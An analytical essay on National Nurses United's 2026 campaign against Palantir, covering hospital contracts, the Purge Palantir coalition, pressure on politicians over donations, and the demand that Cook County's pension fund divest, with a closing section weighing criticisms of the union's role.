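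In August the union was still saying that MaineHealth had refused to disclose the extent of its work with Palantir. That was no longer quite fair, although the contract was still secret and only the contract would show what Palantir is allowed to do with patients' information. The statement also makes the demand harder to grant. If the software does get treatment paid for, canceling it could hurt patients unless MaineHealth finds a replacement. Meg Sinclair, a nurse, argued that another company could provide the same service. She may well be right, since other companies could also check claims against insurers' rules, but nobody has published a comparison.

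The nurses in Maine have won some information, but MaineHealth has not canceled its contract with Palantir. *Tell MaineHealth to End Its Contract with Palantir*, O'Brien's article for the state's AFL-CIO labor federation, shows that the union's allies were still asking for a cancellation after the July 23 rally. New York City's public hospitals dropped Palantir in March, but it is unclear how much the nurses' campaign contributed to that decision.

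### The Purge Palantir coalition

National Nurses United runs much of this campaign with Purge Palantir, a coalition whose members and allies come from several movements. In August National Nurses United quoted supporters from the American Friends Service Committee, the Latino organizing group Mijente, the antiwar group CodePink, Jewish Voice for Peace and the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights. Olivia DiNucci of CodePink said these movements had come together against Palantir, "a common enemy".

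That breadth gets more people to a rally, but it can make trustees in Cook County harder to win over. A trustee who dislikes ICE's methods might vote to sell Palantir and still refuse to sign a statement about genocide in Gaza. The Cambridge council dealt with the same problem by adding a clause saying it was not endorsing the boycott movement against Israel.

The coalition's tools mostly help people find a local target. The American Friends Service Committee's *Purge Palantir* page links to a map of Palantir's customers and other connections, a form for writing to the chief executives of companies that use its software, and a guide to divestment. It also has a recorded workshop on local divestment and boycott campaigns. The tools also include a litany for churches by Candace Bell, a pastor at Trinity United Church of Christ in Chicago.

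The nurses' most-used tool is the Palantir Payroll, a tracker of political donations by the company and its executives, which the coalition launched in January 2026. Federal campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle, so such a list is fairly easy to build and check. The union could therefore go to a senator's home with a dollar figure that the senator would struggle to dispute. It had no comparable figure for Cook County, whose pension fund has no known public list of its shares.

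### Politicians

The union asks politicians to give away contributions they have received from Palantir and its executives and to pledge to take no more. Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, did both in March, giving $49,000 to community groups. National Nurses United's *Registered nurses applaud Rep. Ro Khanna donating $49K in Palantir contributions* (2026) lists Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Representative Pat Ryan of New York among others who had taken the pledge.

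The same month, nurses in San Diego protested against Representative Sara Jacobs, who had received just over $3,500 from Palantir's head of government affairs, according to National Nurses United. The American Friends Service Committee says that Jacobs later redirected the money and that Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico also refused Palantir donations. Nurses in Maine made a similar demand outside the office of Senator Susan Collins, who is not known to have met it.

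The protest at Senator Dick Durbin's Chicago residence on July 15 brought the campaign to Illinois six weeks before the pension rally. National Nurses United's *Nurses, constituents demand Sen. Durbin return donations from Palantir* puts his donations from Palantir executives at more than $14,000. The union wanted him to give that sum to immigrant rights groups. He is not known to have replied. Durbin had already announced that he would not run again in 2026, so he had little reason to fear losing the nurses' votes and little need for future donations.

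Some of the same organizations took part in both Chicago protests. A Cook County Health nurse and Maria Heavener of the Chicago Teachers Union both spoke at Durbin's home, where Heavener wanted the senator to "invest in healthcare and education instead". An officer of the teachers' union said much the same about pension money in August. The local alliance evidently existed before the pension fund protest and reused its earlier arguments there.

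Politicians have been the easiest targets because they give up little by agreeing to the demand. Khanna's $49,000 is about what Palantir took in every four minutes in early 2026. The pledge may make Palantir less respectable in Washington, but it does not commit anyone to vote against the company's contracts.

The pledge also does not cover investments. Local News Matters (2025) found that Khanna's financial disclosures listed two trades in Palantir stock in October 2024 and nine between January and August 2025. Ten of the eleven were purchases. The forms include trades by a spouse or a family trust, so Khanna may not have made any of them. The forms also do not show whether the family still owned the stock in March 2026. When the union applauded Khanna, it could have asked him to sell any Palantir shares, as it wants the pension board to do, but its announcement does not mention the trades.

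The coalition also claims a victory in Chicago that is hard to assess. On August 26, the day before the pension rally, Mayor Brandon Johnson signed an order requiring city contractors to meet certain standards, part of a campaign called "not with our money" (ABC7 Chicago, *Mayor Brandon Johnson signs executive order*, 2026). The American Friends Service Committee lists the order among its "activism wins". *Johnson's order could make contractors 'revisit' practices* (Talamonti, 2026) focuses on a different part of the order, the mayor's wish to know whether contractors reflect the diversity of the taxpayers who fund them. The order applies to companies that do business with the city, not to the investments of the county or any pension fund.

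### What is different about the pension demand

Nurses spoke as constituents when they protested at Durbin's home and as employees at MaineHealth. In Cook County, some of them could speak as members of the fund, about money set aside for their own pensions. Unlike MaineHealth's nurses, they help elect the people they are trying to persuade. The retirement board must also vote in public, whereas MaineHealth's executives could refuse the nurses in a private letter.

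But few of the union's members are in that position. Even if union nurses held every job at Cook County Health, they would make up less than 4 percent of the union's members.

Nurses also can't use a strike, their strongest form of leverage, against the retirement board. A strike at Stroger Hospital would pressure the county, which employs the nurses but does not choose the fund's investments. The union could ask the county to support divestment during contract talks, but even if the county agreed, neither could make the trustees sell.

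The demand is relatively easy to grant because the pension fund would only have to replace one small holding. A hospital that drops Palantir has to replace working software, which could put patients at risk if the change goes badly. But divesting would affect Palantir less directly than canceling a contract, because a sale of shares would not reduce the company's revenue.

### How much weight the union gives to divestment

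The union's documents suggest that divestment began as a local addition to the campaign. The union did not mention the Cook County fund in either national press release for August 27 or on the national sign-up page, National Nurses United's *Join union nurses' Palantir Out Day of Action*, where it addressed hospitals, elected officials and "our government".

The union's press releases had room to mention the pension fund, since they named MaineHealth and HCA, which mattered to particular cities as the fund mattered to Chicago. If the national leadership had considered the $28 million a central issue, it could easily have added a sentence about it.

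The omission does not mean that national leaders opposed the demand or were unaware of it. The union gave the pension demand to Fox 32 along with a statement from its president, Jamie Brown, and the coalition was already teaching people how to run divestment campaigns. A plausible explanation is that the Chicago organizers chose the target with the union's approval, while the national press office wrote for reporters in eight cities.

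By September, divestment had become part of the national message. Akram-Boshar reports that the union wanted all public institutions to end contracts and partnerships with Palantir "and to divest from the company". This demand was broader than August's but, as reported, specified no fund, sum or deadline. Judging by Gazetteer SF's report, the San Francisco march two days into the week of action was about hospitals and ICE.

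The protest at the Illinois State Board of Investment took place on the first day of the same week. The organizers were already protesting at every quarterly meeting, so the board's calendar is enough to explain the date without assuming coordination.

The November announcement is better evidence of commitment, because the union was publicizing a pension meeting on its own account nearly three months after the rally. Divestment still looks secondary to the hospital campaign, though press releases only show what the union wanted reporters to write about, and the union has not published how much staff time or money it spends on each target.

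### Criticisms of the union's role

One objection is that the union also represents nurses who disagree with its position. Some support stricter immigration enforcement or Israel's conduct of the war, but they depend on the union to negotiate their pay. Natasha Kaur, a Kaiser Permanente nurse at the front of the San Francisco march, told Gazetteer SF that most of the nurses she knew wanted Palantir out. Her acquaintances are a poor sample, however, and there is no known poll of the union's members on the question.

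In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case involving an Illinois state employee, the US Supreme Court ruled that public employees cannot be forced to pay a union. A county nurse who dislikes the campaign can therefore stop paying and keep the benefits of the union contract. But the union would still tell trustees what "nurses" want done with her pension fund.

There is little sign that this campaign distracted the union from ordinary work such as pay and staffing, which is another worry about political campaigns. In September the union was negotiating for more than 35,000 nurses at Kaiser Permanente and Sutter Health, and nurses at Olympia Fields Hospital, in Chicago's southern suburbs, planned a one-day strike over what they called retaliation against colleagues who had spoken up. Still, organizing a march takes staff time away from contract work, and the Maine nurses' campaign might have been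 stronger if it had started during their negotiations.

The Department of Homeland Security has accused Chicago Mayor Johnson of punishing businesses that help ICE enforce federal law, according to News Radio KOTA's *Chicago mayor demands companies reveal whether leaders ‘reflect diversity’ for city contracts* (2026). The department is not known to have accused the nurses of this. A private union is free to campaign against a company's lawful business, as consumers and churches do.

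The union's language also leaves it open to criticism. In July it said that Palantir's surveillance systems had fueled the "murders" of two men whom immigration agents had shot in Maine and Texas, but it gave no evidence that the software had led agents to either man. Claims like this may help at a rally, but a trustee who finds no evidence for one has reason to doubt the union's better-supported claims about Medicaid records.

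The union generally describes such campaigning as part of a nurse's job. "Nurses are advocates first," one nurse told Alvarez, adding that nurses are trained to speak up when something is wrong. Blaine Walke, an HCA nurse who supported the February vigil, called it a "personal and professional responsibility". Kennedy gave Kolhatkar a more tactical reason, that "everyone trusts a nurse".

That answer is convincing where Palantir affects patients. If people avoid a hospital because they fear their records will reach ICE, nurses see the consequences and have good reason to object. The answer is less convincing when applied to the fund's shares, because nurses' training gives them no special knowledge of investments. County nurses have a better claim to be heard on that question as members of the fund.
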